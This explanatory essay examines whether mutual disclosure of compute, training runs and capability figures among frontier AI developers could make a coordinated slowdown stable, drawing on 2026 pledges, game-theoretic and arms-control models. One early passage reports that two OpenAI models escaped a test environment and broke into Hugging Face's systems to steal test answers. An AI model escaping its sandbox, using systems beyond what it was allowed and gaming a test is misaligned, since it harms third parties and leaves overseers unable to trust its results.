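# Mutual disclosure among AI developers as a condition for slowing down together

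## What mutual disclosure means and why a slowdown might need it

Mutual disclosure is an arrangement in which each AI developer reveals agreed facts about its work because the others do the same. The facts might be how many chips it runs, which models it is training, or how well those models do on tests. Interest in the idea grew in 2026, when the heads of several leading AI companies said the industry should slow down, and at least one company said it expected to slow down if its rivals did. A developer that makes such an offer needs a way to know whether its rivals have slowed down.

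Frontier developers are the companies or state projects training models at or near the highest capability so far. The main American ones are Anthropic (maker of Claude), OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). China has its own, and how far they trail the American ones matters a lot to the argument. In a coordinated slowdown, several of these developers would reduce their pace under shared conditions, with a pause as the strictest form.

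### How developers make a model, and what rivals can see of it

The main work on a frontier model begins with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text and other data through a neural network, which predicts each next fragment, and software adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. This computation, called the training run, can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers do many small experiments first to avoid spending that much on an untested approach. Proposals for a slowdown often refer to two quantities from the training run, compute and pretraining loss. Compute is the amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

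A freshly pretrained model can do little besides continue a text. The developer makes it useful with further training, by showing it examples of good answers, rewarding it for answers that people prefer, and setting it tasks with checkable results, such as programs that must pass a test. The developer's staff then use the model internally, often for AI research, while others test it. Some models stay internal, and the rest are released to customers through an app or a programming interface.

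When an AI company releases a model, rivals can buy access the same day and run their own tests. They know very little about the development that came before, beyond some data centres, some chip orders, whatever papers the company chooses to publish, and rumour. The company does not share its experimental results, the loss curve, its improvements in method or the models it uses internally.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the company's research institute, points out that public benchmarks cannot reveal how much AI is speeding up AI development itself. The company used its own records to estimate this. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that output was about four times as high with the Mythos Preview model as with no AI, though Anthropic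 thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. A rival could not have worked out the gain from the products on sale.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that one of the two was a research prototype that OpenAI had never intended to release, and that it was more capable than the newly released model beside it. The public learned of this prototype because it escaped. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that the incident had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Outsiders had no way to observe that pause, so they have only his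 word for it.

### Three forms of disclosure

In the most direct form of mutual disclosure, each developer gives the agreed figures to its rivals. Rivals understand the figures immediately, but they are also best placed to profit from them. Competition authorities also take an interest when competitors share plans. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even demonstrably beneficial collaboration.

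Developers can instead report to a trusted third party that receives confidential information from several of them and shares only agreed conclusions, such as that every participant stayed under a limit. Secrets spread less widely this way, but everyone then depends on the third party's competence and independence. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed embedded evaluators. These outside assessors, with continuing, employee-like access to a developer, could play a role of this kind.

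Publication gives rivals, governments and the public the same facts. It needs no intermediary, and anyone can look for inconsistencies. But it also gives the facts to developers who have promised nothing in return, so companies have reason to publish little that is commercially sensitive. Anthropic published figures on its own code, but this disclosure was not mutual because no other company owed anything in exchange.

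A declaration is a developer's formal statement of the agreed facts. It can be false in any of these forms, or true but leave out the one training run that matters. Verification, in which someone other than the developer checks the declaration, is a separate and harder job.

### Why a developer that wants to slow down might not

Mutual disclosure is meant to give AI developers evidence of whether their rivals have slowed down, so that they do not have to guess. The argument for it starts with a developer that thinks the pace is dangerous and would prefer everyone to go slower. If it slows and its rivals do not, they take the lead and attract the customers, staff and investment. The danger also remains, because a less careful company is now in front. Rivals' public statements help little, since a company that meant to race would say the same things. So the developer carries on, and its rivals,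 reasoning the same way, carry on too.

Axios described the situation as the classic prisoner's dilemma. Whether that is the right name makes a practical difference, and the clearest way to see why is the small model that Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, used for a neighbouring problem, investment in safety. Applied to a slowdown, let *p* be the probability that a developer assigns to its rival slowing. Let *a* be the value to the developer of both slowing, *b* of slowing alone, *c* of racing while the rival slows, and *d* of both racing. Slowing is the better choice when

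*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 3, *b* is 0, *c* is 2 and *d* is 1. Slowing is then worth 3*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so the developer should slow if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do so. Its choice therefore depends on its evidence about the rival. If *c* is 4 instead, pulling ahead of a slowed rival becomes the best outcome, and racing is worth 1 + 3*p*, which is more than 3*p* for any value of *p*. This is a true prisoner's dilemma, in which even certainty that the rival has slowed gives the developer no reason to slow too.

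A company that says "we will slow if they do" is implying that its payoffs look like the first set of numbers. That may be true, but outsiders can't easily tell, and payoffs can change as a lead comes within reach.

Disclosure can also change the payoffs if it continues and someone checks it. A developer that races in secret gains less if the others find out within weeks and speed up again, which lowers *c*. A developer that slowed down alone learns sooner that the others did not, which raises *b*. Askell and colleagues listed five things that favour cooperation: high trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, low exposure if others do not reciprocate, little advantage in failing to reciprocate, and a large shared loss if everyone defects. A company can raise trust directly by disclosing information about itself. Exposure and advantage depend on how fast the information arrives. The shared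 gain and the shared loss depend mostly on how dangerous the developers believe the technology is, and they cannot judge that danger from chip counts.

The model assumes, as Askell and colleagues noted, that being first is at least moderately valuable. In many markets late entrants do better, and if that were true of AI, developers would have less fear of losing the lead and the case for an elaborate exchange of information would be weaker. Askell and colleagues also noted that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a game played once than one played repeatedly, which reduces the incentive to cooperate. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors, is the case that most worries the companies now, and it would reduce that incentive in the same way.

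### From a 2019 paper to the pledges of 2026

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield all worked at OpenAI when they wrote their paper, but it was an analysis and did not commit the company or anyone else to anything. They suggested four strategies, one of which was to open more of AI development to appropriate oversight. They added that companies can cooperate on safety while still competing on research.

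In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Signing the letter did not bind any company to stop. Amodei wrote in 2026 that the idea had made little sense at the time, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment (getting AI systems to act as their makers intend). He thinks an extra year or two would be worth a great deal now.

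In December 2025, OpenAI raised information sharing as an issue by itself. Its blog post, as summarised in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it. In the first week of June 2026, two companies stated their positions a day apart. OpenAI's report of 3 June left the decision about pace to governments and did not commit the company to changing its own. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* quoted OpenAI's view that no single "lab, company, or special interest group" should decide how fast AI advances, and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules.

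Anthropic's essay followed on 4 June, and it contains the conditional pledge that most later discussion refers back to. Anthropic wrote that if systems existed that let developers verify one another's slowdown, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that its frontier rivals verifiably did the same. This is a forecast of the company's own conduct with two conditions, and the first, that verification systems exist, had not been met. In that passage, Anthropic firmly commits only to having the Anthropic Institute do research and take actions to help build those systems.

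Anthropic also explained why it would not pause first. One company's pause could start immediately but would mostly change which company leads. A meaningful pause needs several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, each able to check on the others. Checking is difficult because training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos and their inputs also have ordinary uses, and a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. The company left open what would trigger a pause, what would lift it, and who would adjudicate.

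On 28 July employees of the frontier companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A count soon after publication put the number of signatures at 1,224, and the software developer Simon Willison later gave it as 1,324. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. The signers ask the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" the world would need to pace automated AI development deliberately. They do not ask any company to slow now, and they promise nothing on behalf of their employers.

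Two employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, endorsed it anyway. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, a newsletter post that reprints the statement and reactions to it, reports OpenAI as saying that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will have to pace it, and that the company hopes to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said that it supported the petition. The statement does not mention disclosure between companies, but one signer, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, asked for something similar. He wanted stronger domestic transparency about frontier training, internal deployment and the pace of progress, arguing that democratic decisions are impossible if the public and policymakers lack this information. On that view, OpenAI's June position needs disclosure as much as Anthropic's does, because a government has to know how fast AI is developing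 in order to set the pace.

Politicians then began asking the companies to act first. In a text on the New York State Assembly website (2026), state lawmakers called in early September for all frontier laboratories to immediately establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework", jointly negotiated and open to independent third-party verification. They said the framework should not replace government action, which they expected to be too slow.

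Amodei published his plan on 12 September. By pacing he means giving companies adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm it; he says explicitly that he does not mean halting training or technical progress. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company takes in embedded evaluators, who verify that it follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents and help assess training processes as well as finished models.
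2. Frontier companies in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this are legally difficult and would need government support.
3. The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible.

Amodei ranked possible agreements for the third step by difficulty, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. Without such agreements, the second step can produce only a limited slowdown. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) quotes a passage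 in which Amodei wrote that democracies can slow only by as much as American companies lead. If they slowed any further, Chinese projects that had not slowed down would pull ahead.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, but the second step depends on its rivals and the third on governments. The other company heads replied within hours. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right". Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development, said OpenAI would also bring in evaluators, and added that it did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct and said the details needed working through. Only Altman's reply contained something a third party could later check.

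David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves voluntarily, and said that if they did not, the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season stunt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticized Amodei's use of banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors sit among the staff because the government requires it and can punish the bank, while a company that invites monitors in can change or withdraw their access when it becomes inconvenient. That objection applies to every voluntary form of disclosure, and the only answer in the September texts is Amodei's call for governments to make the first step compulsory for other companies.

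The pledge had also narrowed by the end of the year. In June Anthropic had said that it expected to slow or temporarily pause if others did. In November Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026) quoted and disputed this passage in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Amodei added, however, that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. His essay still argued for pacing, and it set out principles for AI legislation and voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them.

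## Deciding whether disclosure would make slowing worthwhile

A developer that has offered to slow down if its rivals do must decide whether their reports would make slowing worthwhile. That depends on how much a rival could gain by racing in secret and how likely the other developers are to find out in time to respond.

### A game with a secret racer

Take two developers that have promised each other to slow down. The payoffs below are illustrative.

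| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer slows** | 10 each | Developer 0, rival 12 |
| **Developer races** | Developer 12, rival 0 | 4 each |

Both developers would rather slow together than race together. But each does better by racing whatever the other does, scoring 12 instead of 10 if the rival slows and 4 instead of 0 if it races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so information alone would not change either developer's choice.

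Information starts to matter when a developer can act on it. Suppose that a developer that catches its rival in time goes back to full speed, so that both end up with the 4 of an open race. Let *d* be the chance of catching the rival in time. Cheating on a rival that keeps its word is then worth

12(1 − *d*) + 4*d* = 12 − 8*d*.

Keeping the promise is worth 10. Compared with that, an undetected cheat gains only 2 and a detected one loses 6, so cheating has no expected advantage once *d*, the chance of detection, reaches 0.25. Monitors could therefore miss three cheats in four and still deter cheating.

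Suppose the prize is 30 instead of 12, perhaps because both developers expect the first self-improving AI to settle the contest for good. Cheating is then worth 30 − 26*d*, and *d* has to reach about 0.77. Monitoring that was once sufficient can therefore become inadequate if the developers come to value the prize more.

These thresholds assume that the rival is slowing as agreed, which a developer can't be sure of. If the rival is racing, slowing is worth 4*d*, since the developer recovers to 4 when it catches the rival and gets nothing when it doesn't. With a prize of 12 and *d* at exactly 0.25, a developer should slow only if it is certain that the rival will. At 0.5, it should slow if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to do so, and at 0.75, a one-in-five chance is enough. Detection well above the threshold is therefore much more useful than detection that just meets it. Good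 detection, combined with a response, turns the prisoner's dilemma into what game theorists call an assurance game, in which each side wants to slow as long as it is confident enough that the other will.

Some developers may already be in an assurance game because they fear the technology too much to want to pull ahead of a rival that has slowed. For them, credible information that rivals are slowing can be enough to make slowing worthwhile. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma could also sincerely make a conditional pledge like Anthropic's, but only if it expected the risk of detection to deter cheating.

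In both versions, a developer that is sure the others will race should race too, unless detection is perfect. Disclosure can make a joint slowdown stable without getting one started. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related point that two states must both be open to an agreement before anyone can work out how to enforce it.

### Knowing where rivals stand

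Figures on training runs and test results show who is ahead as well as who is cheating, and knowing who is ahead can make a race more dangerous. The game covers only what disclosure reveals about cheating.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams, so at *e* = 1 a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

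When every team can see every other team's capability, a leader with a lead of Δ chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. At that level, the runner-up gains nothing by taking more risk to overtake. A leader with a close rival therefore takes very few precautions. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams cut corners, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too.

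With two teams, maximum enmity (*e* = 1) and capability counting for more than risk-taking (*μ* = 2), the paper's formulas put the probability of disaster at 42% when capabilities are public, 33% when each team knows only its own, and zero when no team knows any capabilities. But openness can also reduce the danger, contrary to the abstract's general claim that danger increases with what the teams know. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5, the probability is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when each team knows only its own.

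Armstrong and colleagues also assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. In their model of two states, a state whose capability minus safety exceeds its rival's by *k* wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*mk*)),

where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. At *m* = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer always wins and the result matches the earlier model.

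Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness is high. In their main example, which has high enmity, private knowledge becomes safer when decisiveness (*m*) rises above 6. When luck matters more in the race, cutting corners gains a state little, and a state that can see it is far behind has less reason to take risks. Their example is the missile race of the 1950s, when the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961, when it learned the truth, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 is their example of the opposite case, since a public demonstration by a close rival made the American programme speed up. They chose these cases to show how the model works, so the cases don't test it.

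They expect decisiveness to be high when a race is in its final stages or when the technology improves on an existing one. Frontier AI in 2026 improves on existing technology, and many of the people building it think the race is in its final stages. The leading American companies are also close together. Under the model, publishing every developer's exact position could therefore be a mistake.

A wide gap does not guarantee safety either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, the laggard holds back from a risky technology until it catches up if it is weak or the rivals are only moderately hostile. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same line of work found that a wider gap increases the risk when the rivals are highly hostile.

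None of these race results accounts for the possibility of an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues conceded in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and therefore agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues noted that information plays a different role when states can make their conduct depend on each other's. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, analyses one such pact, in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Whether the pact can prevent a race depends partly on how far the laggard is behind the leader.

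In these models, disclosure is dangerous because it shows rivals how far ahead or behind a developer is. But a slowdown mainly requires developers to show that they have stayed under a limit, and they can do part of this without revealing their best results.

### Checking that rivals have slowed

Even a narrow check on compliance can reveal information that the other side could exploit. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled one state that might arm and another that might monitor it. In their model, an agreement is possible only if some level of openness lets monitoring catch cheating often enough to deter it, while revealing so little else that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it expected the United States to use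 them to bring down the regime.

In the worked game, disclosure can therefore raise the prize for cheating as well as the chance of detection. Suppose that shared records raise *d* from 0.2 to 0.4. That would be enough to deter cheating for a prize of 12, where the threshold is 0.25. But if the rival also learns enough from the records to make its own breakout worth 16, the threshold rises to 0.5 and cheating pays.

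Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be worst where the forbidden activity is small, quick, or similar to something permitted, and where other secrets are closely tied to it. AI training has several of these features. The chips that train a model can also serve customers, and the records that would best prove a training run's purpose would also reveal the developer's methods.

Coe and Vaynman prove that if monitoring revealed nothing a rival could exploit, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. With good enough monitoring, a cheater would do no better than in an open race, and both sides would save what they would have spent on racing. But their model treats monitoring as free. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes the cost of monitoring and finds that slow responses matter a great deal.

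Gan considers two countries that agree to pause frontier development for up to 36 months, with the follower six months behind the leader. The payoffs again form a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one breaks out of the pause and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. As in the game above, cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of detecting it in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

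The leader has to discover a breakout and restart before the follower reaches the leader's frozen position, and the time available for this shrinks as the pause goes on. At first the follower would need 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because most of its progress has come from absorbing the leader's advances, and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding compute during the pause, doubling it every six months. A follower that broke out after a year would need only 8.61 months, and one that broke out after two years only 5.74, even though the visible gap had not changed.

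Monitoring then has to work faster. If discoveries come at random at an average rate of *m* a month, the chance of at least one in a window of *w* months is 1 − exp(−*mw*). (This *m* is unrelated to decisiveness.) Keeping that chance at 32% requires 0.032 discoveries a month at the start and 0.067 by month 24. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, and pausing together raises it by 1.5, so monitoring is worthwhile only if *m* is at most 0.056. The required rate passes that limit at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but each country would lose more from monitoring than it gained from pausing together.

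Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the mechanism deserves more weight than the date:

- Halving the monitoring cost extends cooperation to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.
- If the leader needs two months to restart, cooperation ends at month 10.9.
- If compute doubles every three months, it also ends at month 10.9.
- If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months and no agreement is possible at the original cost.
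- If both countries also commit to the same safety research and verify it, cooperation lasts to month 25.5.

The model also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive win, but in Gan's simulation it isn't necessarily one. A follower that cheated from the first day, while the leader waited out all 36 months, would still be second to reach AI that outperforms human experts in every field. If only reaching that level first mattered, the follower would have much less reason to break out. However, a 32% chance of detection only makes cheating unattractive to a government that weighs the risks, and a country that broke out anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

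Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman treat as central. Including that risk would probably bring the end date forward, because each country would accept less monitoring.

Much of the disagreement among the four models comes from differences in what each side learns and what it can do about it. A developer that sees a close rival has a reason to hurry if there is no agreement, while one that has agreed to slow down has a reason not to cheat if it expects to be caught. Armstrong and colleagues can therefore be right that information is dangerous while Gan is right that a pause depends on it. The dispute over the cost of monitoring matters more for a slowdown, and nobody has measured that cost for AI.

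### Whether disclosure is really a precondition

Anthropic's June pledge makes verification a condition of slowing down. Law, outside observation or one company's restraint might partly substitute for verification.

A government could order its companies to slow. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks that the US government could already require American companies to pace frontier development, with little setup time. Legal penalties would also make cheating less attractive. If a company caught cheating loses a further 8, cheating in the worked game is worth 12 − 16*d*, and the threshold falls from 0.25 to 0.125. It stays above zero because a regulator can't punish cheating it doesn't discover. Companies would therefore still need to disclose information under such a law, though to a regulator instead of to each other. The legislation that Amodei proposed in November, as quoted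 by Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, would make companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would have government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. American law also cannot bind Chinese developers. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take a slowdown of many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require international coordination.

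Outside observation has sometimes been enough in arms control. Coe and Vaynman use the term "closed deal" for an agreement that rests only on what each side can find out for itself, and they cite the limits on large warships between the world wars, which governments could check by espionage. Warships are large, slow to build and hard to mistake for anything civilian. Big data centres are roughly similar, so outsiders might be able to check a limit on building them. A training run is harder to identify from outside, because the same building could be serving customers. Outsiders using satellite images and chip sales might plausibly have a one-in-four chance of catching a secret run in time, but a three-in-four chance is much harder to believe without help from the developer.

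The remaining option is to slow without waiting for anyone, which Anthropic did in a small way in the autumn of 2026. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the file of parameters a thief would need to copy it). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a LessWrong post, reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that no incident prompted the delay, and he called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

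Anthropic delayed a pretraining run by six weeks with no verified disclosure from its rivals, so disclosure is not strictly a precondition for slowing down. But the AI Futures Project's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who reported the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is much smaller than six weeks because Anthropic delayed only that run and continued its research.

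Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research. Lifland estimates that this would do more if the company kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

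Rivals also can't easily tell how much Anthropic has given up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on further training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a sham. Neither could settle the question, and a competitor deciding whether to match the delay would have the same trouble. Records of how Anthropic used its chips during those weeks, before and after the announcement, would bring the competitor much closer to an answer.

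Gan also estimated how much a leader could achieve alone. In the scenario, a leading country that pauses for 12 months while continuing its safety research lowers the probability of a global catastrophe from 80% to 29%. A joint pause of the same length lowers it only slightly further, to 27%. But the leader can't pause alone for longer without the follower overtaking it, whereas a joint pause can continue, and at 24 months it lowers the probability to 7%. These figures assume that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, a 24-month joint pause still leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe. If the more hopeful figures are right, the main benefit of an agreement, and of the disclosure that supports it, comes after the first year. A single American company whose rivals are a few months behind could not pause alone for nearly as long.

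## Choosing figures that would show a real slowdown

A competitor deciding whether to match Anthropic's six-week delay would want evidence from inside the company, such as chip records. Developers could also report on their training runs, how capable the resulting models are, or how much they use those models in research. The nine figures in the table differ in how soon a developer could report them and how much a rival could learn from them.

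| Figure | When a developer could report it | What a rival would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned and rented | Months ahead, from orders | Little that outsiders cannot already estimate |
| Compute per training run | Planned total at the start, exact total at the end | How efficient the methods are, if the rival also knows the results |
| Split of compute between research, training and customer service | Monthly | Product demand and research priorities |
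| Start and end dates of runs | The same day | The likely release timetable |
| Pretraining loss | During the run | How strong the next model will be |
| Scores on capability tests | Days or weeks after training | Little about released models, a lot about internal ones |
| Task time horizons | Weeks or months after training | The same |
| Share of research done by AI | Quarterly, from records and surveys | How fast the developer can improve |
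| Date a new model enters internal use | The same day | That the model exists |

A developer can hold almost any one of these figures steady while its models keep improving, so the choice depends largely on how each figure can mislead.

### Hardware and training runs

The number of chips a developer owns and rents limits what it can do but does not show what it is doing. A company can slow down while its stock of chips grows, or speed up without adding any by moving chips from serving customers to training. Rented chips also need a counting rule, because otherwise the cloud company and the developer renting them might both declare them, or neither might.

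Compute per training run is closer to what a slowdown is meant to limit. Take a run on 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly one Nvidia H100), that lasts 90 days. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the run achieves 40% of the rated speed, its utilisation. A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

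The total is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions, and falls to 2.3 × 10^26 at 30% utilisation. Chips also do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a declaration has to state which format the developer used.

Lawmakers have relied heavily on this kind of number. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that planned AI laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China largely assumed that more pretraining was the route to more capable models, just as companies were turning to other methods. Developers usually keep their totals secret, but Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He said that a threshold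 of 10^26 could miss capable models, and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face break-in outside regulation. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

The chips in the example would reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days and 10^25 in less than three. Over 90 days, about 32,000 chips could reach the higher total and 3,200 the lower one. A limit on very large runs would therefore still allow developers to train frontier models, and smaller clusters are easier to hide. In *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong user backslashN (2026) called the disclosure really bad news for international agreements based on checking compute, and noted that the figure includes training after pretraining. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that McCandlish had said "most", so Anthropic's strongest models may have used more.

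The dates of training runs are easy to report, but developers can also easily adjust them. Anthropic delayed the start of one run by six weeks while continuing its research. A developer could also split a run into stages, resume training an older model, or describe the first weeks as an experiment. An agreement would have to treat all training that contributes to one model as a single run, whatever the developer calls it.

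A breakdown of compute by use would show how the developer used its chips during such a delay. If training falls by half and research experiments double, the developer has probably only changed the order of its work. But the categories overlap. AI agents doing research run on the same kind of servers as a model answering customers, and in much the same way. Reinforcement learning, the further training on tasks with checkable results, also consists largely of the model producing text. A developer could therefore move a lot of frontier work into what looks like ordinary service, so the report would need to separate paying customers from internal users.

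### Better methods with the same compute

Even an honest report of constant compute would not establish a slowdown, because better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same compute. Researchers often combine compute and algorithmic progress into a measure called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by how efficient the algorithms are relative to a starting date.

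Suppose that methods become three times as efficient each year, a factor chosen for illustration. A developer that repeats its 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP run a year later gets a model that would have taken 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods. A repeat after two years would be equivalent to 2.8 × 10^27 FLOP. To hold effective compute constant, the developer would have to cut the run to about 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP after one year and 3.4 × 10^25 after two.

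The true factor is uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public recipes and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, then compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient over the period, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9 times a year. At that rate, a developer that held its compute constant would still have 3.6 times as much effective compute after two years.

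The experiments behind the 1.9 figure used at most 10^19 FLOP per run, about 30 million times less than the run in the example, and tested only public pretraining methods. Frontier companies have private methods and gain a lot from training after pretraining, so 1.9 could easily be too low for them. McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research.

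A graph of results against compute would show a developer's efficiency directly. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) said he would love to see OpenAI's loss figures plotted that way. Such a graph would be one of the most useful for checking a slowdown, but also one of the most valuable to a competitor.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published the loss figures without the compute on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued for using loss to compare developers and to inform shared safety standards. He acknowledged that publication shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed that.

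To calculate the loss, a program called a tokenizer first splits the test text into short pieces called tokens. For each token, the model assigns a probability *p* to the one that actually comes next. Over *N* tokens,

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ).

This quantity is also called log-perplexity. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

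OpenAI measured 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, which correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 40% for the correct token. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, and thinks a similar surge of advances in pretraining itself is conceivable as soon as 2027.

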